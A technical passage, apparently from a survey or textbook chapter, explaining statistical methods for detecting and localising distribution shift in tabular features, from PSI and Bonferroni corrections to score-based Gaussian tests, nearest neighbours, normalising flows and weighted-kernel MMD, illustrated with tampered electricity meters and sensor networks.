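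The position of the bins matters as much as their number. Suppose most households use less than 50 kilowatt-hours a day, but one farm uses 2,000. Ten bins of equal width would each cover 200 kilowatt-hours, so nearly every household would be in the first bin and would stay there even if its consumption doubled. Bins that each hold a tenth of the reference rows would reveal the change, and Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend such bins for skewed data. They also advise repeating the calculation with different numbers of bins. With 200 rows per sample, the 5% threshold for the PSI is 0.095 with 5 bins and 0.30 with 20. If there is no shift, the PSI would therefore exceed a fixed cut-off of 0.10 slightly less than 5% of the time with 5 bins, but far more often with 20.

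Binning also has to handle missing values and values outside the training range. DataRobot's *Data drift* describes ten bins for the range of the training data, two for values above and below it, and one for missing values. If a meter starts to report watt-hours, most of its readings land in the bin for values above the range. NannyML discards missing values before the comparison. Evidently AI's software does too, so its *Customize Data Drift* recommends a separate test on the share of missing values. Without that test, a meter that leaves half its rows blank passes the check as long as the other half looks normal.

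### Correcting for many tests

Suppose none of the 200 columns has changed, and the engineer tests each at the 5% level. She should expect ten false positives, and if the columns are independent, she is almost certain to get at least one.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a feature is flagged only if its p-value is below 0.05/200 = 0.00025. This keeps the chance of even one false flag at or below 5%, however the features depend on each other. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* instead controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false flags among all flags. It sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/K, and flags the features with the k smallest p-values.

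Here is a small example with ten columns.

| Rank | Column | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evening consumption | 0.0004 | 0.005 |
| 2 | Tariff | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| 3 | Indoor temperature | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| 4 | Floor area | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 5 | Age of building | 0.041 | 0.025 |
| 6–10 | Five other columns | Above 0.10 | 0.030–0.050 |

Without a correction, the engineer would flag five columns. The Bonferroni limit is 0.005 for every column, and only evening consumption and tariff meet it. Benjamini–Hochberg flags four columns, because floor area, which has the fourth-smallest p-value, is the last to meet its limit. Indoor temperature misses its own limit, but the procedure still flags it because its p-value is smaller than floor area's.

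Benjamini–Hochberg is usually the better choice for producing a list of columns to inspect, since one false lead among many good ones does little harm. Bonferroni is better if a single alarm takes the model out of service. Ba states the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee for independent tests. It also holds under some kinds of positive dependence, but an engineer can't assume it holds for 200 related columns. Both corrections need p-values, and a fixed cut-off on the PSI has no stated error rate to correct, so she first has to convert each PSI into a p-value with the chi-square distribution.

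### Small changes in large samples

A p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the change. The chi-square law multiplies the PSI by nm/(n + m), so any change, however small, becomes significant with enough rows. Suppose the share of rows with high consumption rises from 50% to 50.5%. If the samples show exactly these shares, the p-value is 0.82 with 1,000 rows on each side, 0.025 with 100,000 and about 10⁻¹² with a million. The PSI is 0.0001 in all three cases. Real features rarely keep the same distribution from one month to the next, so on a table with millions of rows a test can flag nearly every column, with or without a correction.

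The engineer therefore also needs an *effect size*, which measures how large the change is and does not grow with the number of rows. D, the PSI and the plain difference in shares all work. Ba recommends reporting the p-value together with the estimated divergence, its confidence interval and the contribution of each category. He also offers a scale on which a divergence below 0.01 is negligible and one above 0.20 is large, but he gives no derivation, so the scale has the same weakness he criticises in the PSI cut-offs. Whether a change is large enough to matter depends on how the model uses the feature.

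Potgieter and colleagues build the effect size into the test by asking whether any category's share has moved by more than a tolerance δ. They find the distribution within that tolerance that would give the largest expected chi-square statistic, and raise the critical value to allow for it. With ten equally common categories, known reference shares, 10,000 query rows and a tolerance of one percentage point, the 5% critical value rises from 16.9 to about 145.

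However, their recommended setting undoes much of this by making δ a multiple of the sampling error, so the tolerance shrinks as the data grow. In their examples, it falls from 4 percentage points with 50 rows and 5 categories to 0.15 with 10,000 rows and 20 categories. The critical value then no longer depends on the number of rows, and the test becomes an ordinary chi-square test with a stricter threshold. An engineer who wants to ignore changes below one percentage point has to fix δ at that value herself.

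### What monitoring tools do by default

According to their documentation, vendors use the same few statistics but different rules for raising an alarm. The table below covers Evidently AI, DataRobot and three other tools: the open-source library Alibi Detect (Seldon's *alibi_detect.cd.ks* and related pages), the Databricks data platform (*Monitor metric tables*), and Microsoft's cloud service Azure Machine Learning (*Azure Machine Learning model monitoring*).

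| Documentation | Statistic for each feature | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Evidently AI, up to 1,000 reference rows | KS for numbers, chi-square for categories, a test of proportions for two-valued features | p-value of 0.05 |
| Evidently AI, more than 1,000 reference rows | Wasserstein distance for numbers, Jensen–Shannon distance for categories | Distance of 0.1 |
| Seldon | KS for numbers, chi-square for categories | p-value of 0.05 with Bonferroni |
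| DataRobot | PSI | 0.15 |
| Databricks | KS, chi-square, PSI and several distances | Users write their own alerts; a PSI of 0.2 counts as significant |
| Microsoft | Choice of KS, chi-square, PSI, Jensen–Shannon or Wasserstein | Set by the user or a preset value |

The *Wasserstein distance* is the area between the two curves F_ref and F_query. If every value moves by the same amount, the distance equals that amount. Evidently's software divides it by the feature's standard deviation. The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so a distance of 0.1 corresponds to a PSI of about 0.08, close to Lewis's lower cut-off.

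Switching from p-values to distances for larger data keeps trivial changes from raising alarms, but the switch depends only on the size of the reference data. Suppose the reference data have a million rows and the query batch has 100. The batch average then has a standard error of 0.1 standard deviations, and the Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the difference between the two averages. As with the PSI cut-offs, an unchanged column can therefore raise a false alarm, and here it will exceed a threshold of 0.1 standard deviations at least 32% of the time.

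The tool's default settings also determine which data count as normal. Microsoft recommends training data as the reference for input features, but its automatic setup compares new inputs with recent inputs to the deployed model. If a thermometer gets stuck on one reading, both samples soon contain that reading, and the alarm stops even though the thermometer is still broken.

### Two errors that no threshold removes

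Even with a calibrated threshold and plenty of data, screening features one at a time misses a change that affects only how features depend on each other. With the replayed meter readings, D and the PSI differ from zero only by chance, so the program flags the replayed column no more often than a healthy one.

Screening also flags every feature whose marginal distribution changed because something else changed. In the earlier example, a fault added one unit to every heating reading, and the bill rose as a result. D is 0.28 for heating and 0.23 for the bill, both far above the threshold of 0.061 for two samples of 1,000 rows each. Neither correction for multiple tests removes the bill, because its distribution did change and the flag is not a false discovery.

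Sorting the flagged columns by effect size does not reliably put the faulty one first. Suppose the table also holds each household's 30-day average of the heating readings. Once the fault has lasted a month, this average has also risen by one unit, but it varies less between rows than the daily readings. If its variance is a quarter of the daily readings' variance, its D is 0.52, and it ranks above the faulty column.

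The number of flagged columns is no better as a measure of severity. By default, Evidently AI's software reports a shift in the whole dataset when half the columns have changed. In a dataset of 200 columns, a broken meter would trigger this alarm if its readings feed 120 other columns, but would change only one column if they feed none. A program has to examine the bill and the heating reading together to find out that the bill changed only because the reading did.

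## Testing each feature given the others with a Gaussian model

A test of full conditionals detects the replayed readings and, after the heating fault, leaves the bill off the list. Kulinski and colleagues built such a test for sensor networks in which an adversary controls some but not all of the devices.

For each feature j, the null hypothesis is that p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) = q(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) for every value of x₋ⱼ, which stands for all the features except j. The test needs a number that measures how far the full conditional has moved. Kulinski and colleagues use the *expected conditional distance*,

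γⱼ = E[φ(p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ), q(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ))],

where φ is any divergence between two distributions of a single variable, and the average runs over the values of the other features. For example, φ could be the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, calculated afresh for each setting of the other features.

Calculating γⱼ this way is slow. Many density models give only the joint density p(x). To get one full conditional, a program has to evaluate p(x) on a grid of values of xⱼ, with the other features fixed, and then rescale the results. With 200 features and 100 grid points per feature, that takes 20,000 evaluations for one row.

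### One gradient for all the full conditionals

The method avoids the grid by using the *score*, the gradient of the log density with respect to the input:

s(x) = (∂ log p(x)/∂x₁, …, ∂ log p(x)/∂x_d).

In most of statistics, "score" means the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to a model's parameters. Hyvärinen (2005), in *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching*, used the derivative of the log density with respect to the data because he wanted to fit models whose density is known only up to a constant factor. The logarithm turns that factor into an added constant, and differentiation removes it.

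The same step removes everything in the joint density that does not belong to the full conditional of feature j. By the definition of a conditional density,

log p(x) = log p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) + log p(x₋ⱼ).

The last term does not contain xⱼ, so its derivative with respect to xⱼ is zero. The j-th component of the score is therefore the derivative of feature j's log full conditional, and one gradient contains this derivative for all d features. For a neural network that outputs a density, computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass.

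Conversely, if the j-th components of the two scores agree everywhere, the two full conditionals are the same. Their logarithms can differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on xⱼ, and this amount must be zero because both densities integrate to 1. The argument requires a positive density over the whole range of xⱼ. In practice, the score barely changes when only the shares of widely separated clusters change.

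The *Fisher divergence* is the expected squared length of the difference between two scores. A squared length is a sum over components, so the divergence splits into one part for each feature:

γⱼ = E_p[(s_q,ⱼ(x) − s_p,ⱼ(x))²] + E_q[(s_q,ⱼ(x) − s_p,ⱼ(x))²].

The definition in *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) averages over only one of the two distributions. Kulinski and colleagues average over each distribution and add the two results, so the total does not depend on which sample counts as the reference. In their experiments, they estimate the averages from 30 rows of each sample.

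### The Gaussian formulas

The simplest density model for many columns is the multivariate normal, or Gaussian, distribution, which has only a mean for each column and a covariance for each pair. The program fits one Gaussian to the reference data and another to the query data. Let μ_p and μ_q be the two mean vectors, Σ_p and Σ_q the covariance matrices, and P and Q the inverses of those matrices. Apart from a constant, the reference log density is −½(x − μ_p)ᵀP(x − μ_p), and its gradient is −P(x − μ_p). The difference between the scores is then

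s_q(x) − s_p(x) = P(x − μ_p) − Q(x − μ_q) = P(μ_q − μ_p) + (P − Q)(x − μ_q).

If the covariances are equal, P = Q and the second term vanishes. The difference is then the inverse covariance matrix times the mean shift, and it is the same for every row. If the covariances differ, the second term varies from row to row but averages zero over the query distribution, so the squares add up:

E_q[(s_q,ⱼ − s_p,ⱼ)²] = [P(μ_q − μ_p)]ⱼ² + [(P − Q)Σ_q(P − Q)]ⱼⱼ.

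The average over the reference distribution has the same form, with Q in place of P in the first term and Σ_p in place of Σ_q in the second.

The second term detects replayed readings. In the example of the three neighbouring meters, the readings correlate at 0.6 in every pair until a thief replays old readings on meter 1. If each meter's readings have variance 1, P has 1.82 on the diagonal and −0.68 everywhere else. In the query data, meter 1 is unrelated to the others, so its diagonal entry in Q is 1 and its other entries are 0. The entries of Q for meters 2 and 3 are 1.56 on the diagonal and −0.94 off it. Although no mean has changed, the formula ranks meter 1 clearly first, with γ = 2.98 compared with 0.93 for each of the others.

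The formulas need invertible covariance matrices. A thermometer stuck at 4 degrees has zero variance, and a table that records one temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit has a redundant column. In both cases the joint distribution has no density, and *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* points out that the Fisher divergence is not well defined. An engineer should remove constant and duplicate columns before fitting the Gaussians. The single-column screen already detects the stuck thermometer.

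### A tie between the faulty column and its cause

In the chain cold → heating → bill, the reference log density is −½[x₁² + (x₂ − x₁)² + (x₃ − x₂)²]. Reading off the coefficients gives a matrix P with rows (2, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1). The meter fault raises the means of heating and the bill by one unit and leaves the covariances alone, so the mean shift is (0, 1, 1) and

P(μ_q − μ_p) = (−1, 1, 0).

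Subtracting the scores in the other order only flips the signs. The bill gets zero, which is correct. Cold and heating have equal squares, so choosing the largest statistic cannot identify the faulty meter. In a real sample, either of the two could be larger by chance.

The two columns appear together because the log density of a causal graph is a sum with one term, log p(xᵢ | direct causes of xᵢ), for each variable. If one variable's mechanism changes, only its term changes. That term contains only the variable and its direct causes, so the derivatives with respect to all other variables stay the same. Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024) prove this for any causal model in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning*. They also prove that the derivatives with respect to the variable and all its direct causes do change if each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise,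 as in the chain.

Kulinski and colleagues assume that sensor readings have no causal effect on each other. The chain breaks this assumption because the supplier calculates the bill from the faulty reading. If the bill came from a second register that still works, the mean shift would be (0, 1, 0) and the score difference (−1, 2, −1), which ranks heating first. The method is therefore better suited to a network of separate devices than to a table in which some columns affect others.

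The ranking also depends on units. If the supplier recorded heating in watt-hours instead of kilowatt-hours, the heating component in the chain would shrink from 1 to 0.001, and the working thermometer would rank first. In *Weighted Fisher divergence for high-dimensional Gaussian variational inference*, Chen, Nott and Tan (2025) derive the same Gaussian formula, summed over all features, and note that the Fisher divergence is not invariant to changes of units.

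Dividing each column by its standard deviation removes the units but can still rank the features in the wrong order. Suppose two temperatures each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, and a heat-flow meter reads their difference plus noise with variance 0.1. If the meter gains an offset of one unit, all three score components have size 10. The meter's readings have a variance of 0.3, so standardising reduces its component to 5.5 and leaves the thermometers' components at 10.

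A better choice is to divide component j by √Pⱼⱼ. When the covariances are equal, this gives the shift in the conditional mean of feature j, measured in conditional standard deviations. With this scaling, if only one column is offset, that column always ranks first, because Pⱼₖ² < PⱼⱼPₖₖ for any two columns of an invertible covariance matrix. For the heat-flow meter, the scaled values are 3.2 for the meter and 2.6 for each thermometer. In the original chain, the offset spreads to the bill and the scaled values are −0.71, 0.71 and 0, so the tie remains.

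A change in noise produces the same tie. If the heating meter becomes less precise and the variance of ε₂ rises from 1 to 2, γ is 0.75 for cold and heating and zero for the bill. Varıcı, Shanmugam and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Intervention Target Estimation in Linear Models*, resolve such ties by repeating the comparison on subsets of the columns. They clear a column if its diagonal entry in the inverse covariance matrix is unchanged in at least one subset. Cold is cleared because its variance is unchanged when it is taken alone, and the bill is cleared because its entry is unchanged when all three columns are present. The entry for heating changes in every subset, so heating is the source.

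This procedure does not require the graph, but it assumes linear relations, no hidden common causes and no changes that cancel out. Replayed readings violate the last assumption by design. When the table holds only weather and consumption, each column on its own has the same variance as before, so the procedure finds no shift in either. The number of subsets can also grow exponentially in larger tables.

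### From statistics to a list of sensors

Even without a shift, every γⱼ is positive because two samples never give exactly the same fitted Gaussian. Kulinski and colleagues use a *bootstrap* to estimate how large γⱼ can be by chance. The bootstrap simulates new samples by drawing rows from the existing ones. The procedure for d features is as follows.

1. Fit a Gaussian to each sample and calculate γ₁, …, γ_d.
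2. Pool the reference and query rows, draw two new samples from the pool, refit both Gaussians and calculate the d statistics again. Both new samples come from the same pool, so any difference between them is due to chance.
3. Repeat step 2 many times. The threshold for feature j is the value that its simulated statistics exceed in a share 0.05/d of the repetitions, which is the Bonferroni correction.
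4. Raise an alarm if any γⱼ is above its threshold.
5. After an alarm, flag the feature with the largest γⱼ, or the k largest if there is time to inspect k sensors.

With 25 sensors, each threshold cuts off the top 0.2% of the simulated values, so estimating it takes well over 500 repetitions. For the electricity supplier's 200 columns, it would take well over 4,000. Fitting a Gaussian is fast enough to repeat this many times, but refitting a large neural density model thousands of times may be too slow.

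The error guarantee covers only the alarm. Kulinski and colleagues set no significance level for step 5, and a NeurIPS referee of their paper asked how well the method controls the false discovery rate. The method cannot control this rate when k is fixed in advance. If k is 3 and only one sensor is compromised, at least two of the three flags are false.

### Results with 25 simulated sensors

In their main simulation, Kulinski and colleagues generated readings for 25 sensors whose dependence followed one of four graphs. In the complete graph, every sensor depends directly on every other. In the cycle, each depends on its two neighbours. In the grid, inner sensors depend on four others and those on the border depend on fewer. In the random graph, each pair has a 10% chance of a direct link. They drew correlated normal values, then transformed each sensor's values to give it a Beta marginal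 with most of its mass near 0 and 1. This combination of Gaussian dependence with other marginals is a *Gaussian copula*. They simulated a replay by shuffling one sensor's query readings among the rows.

They set the difficulty by the *mutual information* between a sensor and the others, which is zero if the sensor is independent of them and grows with the strength of the dependence. For normal variables it equals −½ log(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the sensor's variance that the others explain. At a mutual information of 0.2, the others explain 33% of the variance before the transformation to Beta values, and at 0.01 they explain 2%.

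The table shows precision and recall, averaged over the four graphs, when the suspect sensor is not specified in advance. A result counts as correct only if the program raises an alarm and identifies the right sensor.

| Method | Mutual information 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Seconds per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, score | 0.93 / 0.96 | 0.92 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.55 | 0.61 / 0.13 | 0.044 |
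| Gaussian, KS statistic | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.73 | 0.86 / 0.46 | 0.58 / 0.10 | 1.408 |
| KS test of marginals | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.50 / 0.00 | 0.25 / 0.00 | 0.25 / 0.00 | 0.200 |

The marginal test fails because shuffling leaves the same set of values in the column, so it can identify the right sensor only by chance. The second method uses the same fitted Gaussians as the first but takes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic as φ, comparing the full conditionals using 1,000 values drawn from each model. It is 32 times slower than the score and finds fewer attacks. A variant that uses nearest neighbours instead of a Gaussian finds more of the weakest attacks, with a recall of 0.36, but has lower precision at every level.

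Precision falls from 0.93 to 0.61 because the number of correct verdicts drops from about 288 to 39, not because false alarms become more common. Half of the 600 runs in each setting contained an attack, and the averages imply between 20 and 25 wrong verdicts per 600 runs at every level. Precision would also fall if attacks were rarer. With a recall of 0.96, a false-alarm rate of 5% and an attack in one batch out of 100, only about 16% of the alarms would name a compromised sensor.

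Searching all 25 sensors also lowers recall. When the user tested only one sensor, chosen in advance, recall was 0.88 at a mutual information of 0.05, compared with 0.55 in the table. At a mutual information of 0.01, it was still only 0.20.

The researchers then attacked three sensors at once. They shuffled the three sensors' readings together, so the readings still matched each other but no longer matched those of the other 22. The program flagged three sensors after every alarm. At a mutual information of 0.2, it detected every attack on all four graphs. Identifying the attacked sensors was harder, as these precision and recall values show.

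| Graph | Mutual information 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.71 / 0.78 | 0.60 / 0.64 | 0.49 / 0.49 |
| Cycle | 0.74 / 0.81 | 0.66 / 0.71 | 0.53 / 0.54 |
| Grid | 0.74 / 0.81 | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.50 |
| Random | 0.44 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.45 / 0.44 |

A recall of 0.78 means the program found 2.3 of the three sensors on average. On the complete graph, precision fell from 0.75 with two compromised sensors to 0.58 with five, and recall fell from 0.83 to 0.68. Both fell because each attack also removes information that the program needs to check the other sensors.

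The random graph gave the worst results, and its sparse links probably explain part of this. With a 10% chance of each link, about 8% of the sensors have no neighbour, and no test can detect a shuffled sensor that was independent to begin with. Another 21% have exactly one neighbour. If sensor j depends only on sensor h and someone shuffles j, the ratio of the two joint densities reduces to

q(x)/p(x) = p(xⱼ)p(xₕ)/p(xⱼ, xₕ).

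Here j and h have the same marginal and a Gaussian copula, so swapping them does not change this expression. The two statistics are therefore equal, and the program's choice between j and h is a guess. In the other three graphs, every sensor has at least two neighbours.

### Why the Gaussian fit worked on bimodal data

Shuffling a sensor's column, as the attack does, reduces its correlations with the other columns to about zero. A fitted Gaussian includes every pairwise correlation, so it can detect the attack without describing the readings accurately. The transformation to Beta values keeps each sensor's readings in the same order, so sensors that were correlated before it remain correlated. Kulinski and colleagues argue that the Gaussian methods had no significant advantage in the simulation because a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends looks nothing like a normal distribution, but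 that difference does not remove the correlations the Gaussian model uses to detect the attack.

The simulation therefore tests unusual marginals but not unusual dependence. Suppose a household uses electricity for heating in winter and cooling in summer, so that its consumption is T² plus noise, where T is the temperature relative to a mild day and follows N(0, 1). Consumption depends strongly on temperature, but their correlation is zero because hot and cold days cancel out. If the thief replays old consumption readings, the means, variances and correlation stay the same. The two fitted Gaussians then differ only by sampling noise, so the test can't detect the attack no matter how many rows are used.

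The derivation of the score does not depend on the Gaussian model. The software that Kulinski and colleagues released keeps the density model separate from the test, so a user can replace the Gaussian with a *normalising flow*, a density model that is more flexible but needs more data.

Later comparisons by other researchers support the advantage over marginal tests but not the method's overall accuracy. In *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction*, Barrabés and colleagues applied ten kinds of corruption to tables of real data. The Gaussian score test detected shuffled columns, on which the univariate methods failed completely. But its overall F1 score was lower than that of their own classifier-based method, even when they gave the score test the number of corrupt features.

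### Tables with categorical columns

A score requires a derivative, which a categorical column such as tariff doesn't have. *Anomaly Detection and Localisation using Mixed Graphical Models* (Laby, Roueff and Gramfort, 2016) instead uses the full conditionals directly. Its model has a parameter for each column and each pair of columns, and the columns may be continuous or two-valued. A column with more categories is split into several two-valued ones. Given all the other columns, a continuous column follows a normal distribution, and a logistic regression gives the probability of each value of a two-valued column.

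The program learns the model from normal data and then processes new rows one at a time. For a continuous column, let e be the value the model expects given the rest of the row, and σ the conditional standard deviation. The program calculates

s = δ(x − e)/σ − δ²/2,

which is the log of how much more likely the reading would be if the conditional mean had moved by δ standard deviations. It keeps a running total for each column and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. Without a change, s averages −δ²/2, so the total stays near zero. After a change of more than δ/2 standard deviations in the expected direction, it rises until it passes a threshold. A second total with −δ covers changes in the opposite direction, and two-valued columns have a similar statistic.

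Laby and colleagues tested this on simulated data with four continuous and four two-valued columns, using 50 normal rows followed by 50 altered ones. When they changed a parameter of one continuous column, only that column's statistic rose, while a test of marginals showed a change in all four continuous columns. However, the change they chose alters exactly one full conditional, which is what their method measures. The heating fault would raise the statistics of both cold and heating, as it does with the score. They also used the true parameters instead of estimated ones, and they show plots of example runs without error rates.

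## Testing without assuming a distribution

The Gaussian test could not detect the replayed readings of a household that uses electricity for both heating and cooling, because the household's consumption depends on temperature but is not correlated with it. Detecting such a change requires a method that does not assume the shape of the dependence. Researchers have tried comparing similar rows directly, fitting more flexible density models, and using a kernel to search for the features on which the samples differ.

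### Comparing rows that have similar values elsewhere

Kulinski and colleagues also estimated full conditionals with *nearest neighbours*. To test feature j at a given row, they found the k reference rows and the k query rows closest to it on all the other features. They then compared the two sets of values of feature j with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, D. As with the score, they averaged the results over 30 rows from each sample and set the threshold with the bootstrap.

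In the household example, consumption is T² plus noise, where T is the temperature relative to a mild day. Here are some invented readings for k = 5, measured relative to the household's base load:

| Temperature | Consumption in reference neighbours | Consumption in query neighbours (replayed) | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| T near 2 | 3.1, 3.8, 4.2, 4.6, 5.3 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 1.7, 4.4 | 0.8 |
| T near 0 | −0.8, −0.3, 0.1, 0.5, 1.1 | −0.2, 0.3, 0.8, 1.9, 5.0 | 0.4 |

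On days near T = 2, four of the five replayed readings are lower than every reference reading, so D is 0.8. But two samples of only five values from the same distribution give a D of at least 0.8 about 8% of the time, and their average D is 0.46. A single row is therefore weak evidence, and we need to compare even the average D over many rows with the average expected by chance.

The method gets worse as the number of features grows, because the nearest rows get farther away. Suppose the other features are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a box around a row must contain 1% of the data. The box has to be 0.01 wide with one other feature, 0.1 wide on each side with two, and 0.63 with ten. For a network of 25 sensors, which leaves 24 others, the width is 0.83, and for the electricity supplier's 200 columns it is 0.98. A box that wide barely restricts each of the other features,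 so the values of feature j inside it roughly follow the marginal distribution, which a replay leaves unchanged. Real columns depend on each other, which makes the problem less severe, but columns unrelated to feature j still add to the distances.

The next table gives precision and recall in the simulation with 25 sensors, both when the program searched all of them and when the user named one in advance.

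| Mutual information | Neighbours, all sensors | Gaussian score, all sensors | Neighbours, one sensor | Gaussian score, one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.653 / 0.822 | 0.93 / 0.96 | 0.983 / 0.664 | 0.96 / 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.609 / 0.699 | 0.92 / 0.86 | 0.960 / 0.399 | 0.96 / 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 0.561 / 0.524 | 0.87 / 0.55 | 0.892 / 0.138 | 0.94 / 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 0.478 / 0.363 | 0.61 / 0.13 | 0.581 / 0.021 | 0.76 / 0.20 |

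Kulinski and colleagues write that the score test had the best precision and recall. They dropped nearest neighbours from their other experiments because it performed poorly and was slow, taking 2.2 seconds per test, about 50 times as long as the score test. Nearest neighbours did have higher recall when dependence was weakest and the program searched all the sensors, but they leave this exception out of their summary.

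This is probably due more to a looser alarm threshold than to a more sensitive method. At a mutual information of 0.2, the averages imply about 247 correct and 131 wrong verdicts in 600 runs. At most 53 of the wrong verdicts can come from the 300 attacked runs, so at least 78 must be false alarms in the 300 runs without an attack, a rate of at least 26% against a target of 5%. When the user named the sensor, which should make the task easier, the false-alarm rate was only 1–2%, and recall at the weakest dependence fell to 0.021. A fair comparison would set both methods to the same false-alarm rate.

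*A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors* (2024) compares conditional distributions with a kernel instead of D. Its statistic averages zero when the conditionals agree, rather than a positive value like the 0.46 above, and is approximately normal in large samples. With enough data, the test detects any fixed difference between the conditionals. To localise a shift, an engineer would have to run it once for each feature, and the neighbours would still be far away in a table with many features.

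### Scores from a normalising flow

A density model uses all the rows at once, so it does not need close neighbours. A *normalising flow* is an invertible function f that turns each row x into a vector of independent standard normal values. The density of the data then follows from

log p(x) = log φ(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|,

where φ is the standard normal density and J is the matrix of derivatives of f. The second term accounts for how much f stretches or compresses the space around x. Software fits f by making the observed rows as probable as possible, and automatic differentiation of log p(x) gives the score.

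In the household example, suppose the noise has variance 1 and let C be consumption. The function f(T, C) = (T, C − T²) turns the reference data into two independent standard normal values, and its Jacobian determinant is 1. The log density is therefore −½T² − ½(C − T²)² plus a constant, and its derivative with respect to C is T² − C. At T = 2 and C = 1, the derivative is 3. After the replay, consumption no longer depends on temperature, so the derivative at C = 1 is about −0.4 at every temperature. A flow that learns both distributions can therefore detect the attack that the Gaussian model missed.

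The test uses the slope of the log density (the score), which can be far off even when software has fitted the density closely. If the fitted log density has a ripple of 0.01 × sin(100x), the density is wrong by only about 1%, but the score is wrong by up to 1. Shifting a standard normal column by one standard deviation would change the score by the same amount. Two flows fitted to samples from the same distribution will have different ripples, which raises the threshold and hides real shifts. Smoother models reduce the ripples but may miss real structure.

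Refitting a flow for every bootstrap sample is slow, so Kulinski and colleagues used a two-layer flow built from principal component analysis and histograms instead of a neural network. They also calculated one threshold from 500 stretches of clean data and reused it for every batch.

This flow was tested on data about household energy use, gas sensors and COVID-19 deaths in ten parts of the United States. In half the trials, one column of the query data was shuffled. The table shows precision and recall for identifying that column, with the rows first put in random order to remove any dependence on time.

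| Data | Gaussian score | Flow score |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.75 / 0.96 | 0.64 / 0.77 |
| Gas sensors | 0.57 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.70 |
| COVID-19 | 0.41 / 0.45 | 0.36 / 0.31 |

The researchers report that the flow improved precision on the energy and gas data. In the table, however, precision at identifying the attacked column improved only on the gas data, and recall was lower on all three datasets. With the rows in their original order, natural changes over time raised the threshold, and the flow found at most 4% of the attacked columns. These results cover one small flow on three datasets, so a better model might do more, but they give no reason to expect extra flexibility alone to improve localisation.

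### Giving each feature a weight in a kernel

Kernel methods avoid estimating a density at all. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) cannot name a feature on its own, but Mitsuzawa and colleagues make it do so by giving each feature j a weight aⱼ in the kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−(1/d) Σⱼ aⱼ²(xⱼ − yⱼ)² / γⱼ²).

Here d is the number of features and γⱼ is the median distance between values of feature j. Scaling by γⱼ removes the units, and a weight of zero removes the feature from the comparison. With the replayed readings, each column's marginal is unchanged, so MMD is zero if only one of the two columns has a nonzero weight. It is positive when both do, so a search for weights that give a large MMD has to keep both columns.

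The weights should make the test as powerful as possible. When the distributions differ and the samples are large, the estimate of MMD² is approximately normal, so power depends mainly on its size relative to its standard deviation σ. Following earlier work by Sutherland and colleagues, the method maximises this ratio, but it adds a penalty on the weights. It minimises

−log(MMD² / σ) + λ Σⱼ |aⱼ|,

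where a larger λ pushes more weights to zero. The penalty is necessary because some useless features don't affect the ratio. If a sensor reports the same constant in both samples, its weight makes no difference to the kernel, and without a penalty the weight simply stays at its starting value of 1. In one simulation, these leftover weights buried those of the two features that had really changed.

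The right λ depends on the shift, and in practice nobody knows how many features changed. The first of two algorithms chooses λ as follows.

1. Split both samples at random into training and validation halves.
2. For each candidate λ, find the best weights on the training half and select the features whose weights stand clear of the rest.
3. On the validation half, calculate the power ratio with those weights. Then run a permutation test on the selected features alone, without weights.
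4. Among the candidates with a p-value below 0.05, choose the one with the highest power ratio. If there are none, choose the smallest p-value.

The power ratio favours including features that help separate the samples. The permutation test penalises irrelevant features, since they add noise when every selected feature counts equally. A second algorithm repeats the procedure over ten random splits and averages the weights across splits and candidates, ignoring any result with a p-value of 0.05 or more.

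Mitsuzawa and colleagues simulated 20 features, two of which changed, with 200 rows in each sample. The changes included shifts in mean, variance and shape, and one in correlation alone. When only the correlation changed, the weighted kernel found both features, while a competing method that calculates a separate MMD for each feature found neither. It was harder to detect the change from a normal distribution to a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance. To reach an F1 score of about 0.87, the averaging algorithm needed 600 rows and the first algorithm 1,200.

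These simulations are easier than most real tables. The 18 unchanged features were independent of each other and of the two that changed, so none of them could shift along with a changed feature, as the bill does with a faulty heating reading. The change in correlation was also extreme, because the two features went from independent to identical.

The researchers also tried the averaging algorithm on a simulated water network with 33 pressure sensors. They compared hourly readings from the week before a leak with those from the week it began. The algorithm selected five sensors, and the one with by far the highest weight was close to the leaking pipe. Hourly pressure readings are not independent, so the p-values the algorithm uses are unreliable here, and the test covered only one leak.

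The method is slow on large tables. With 100,000 rows in each sample, computing MMD once requires comparing about 20 billion pairs of rows, and the search must compute it many times for each λ and each split. A faster estimate, which uses only a fraction of the pairs, was much less accurate at selecting features. Barrabés and colleagues describe current localisation methods in general as either inaccurate or unable to scale to large tables with many features.

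The variance formula also assumes samples of equal size, but a deployed model usually has far more reference data than query data. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) extends the theory to samples of unequal size, so an engineer may not have to discard reference rows to match a small query batch.

### Setting a limit on the number of features

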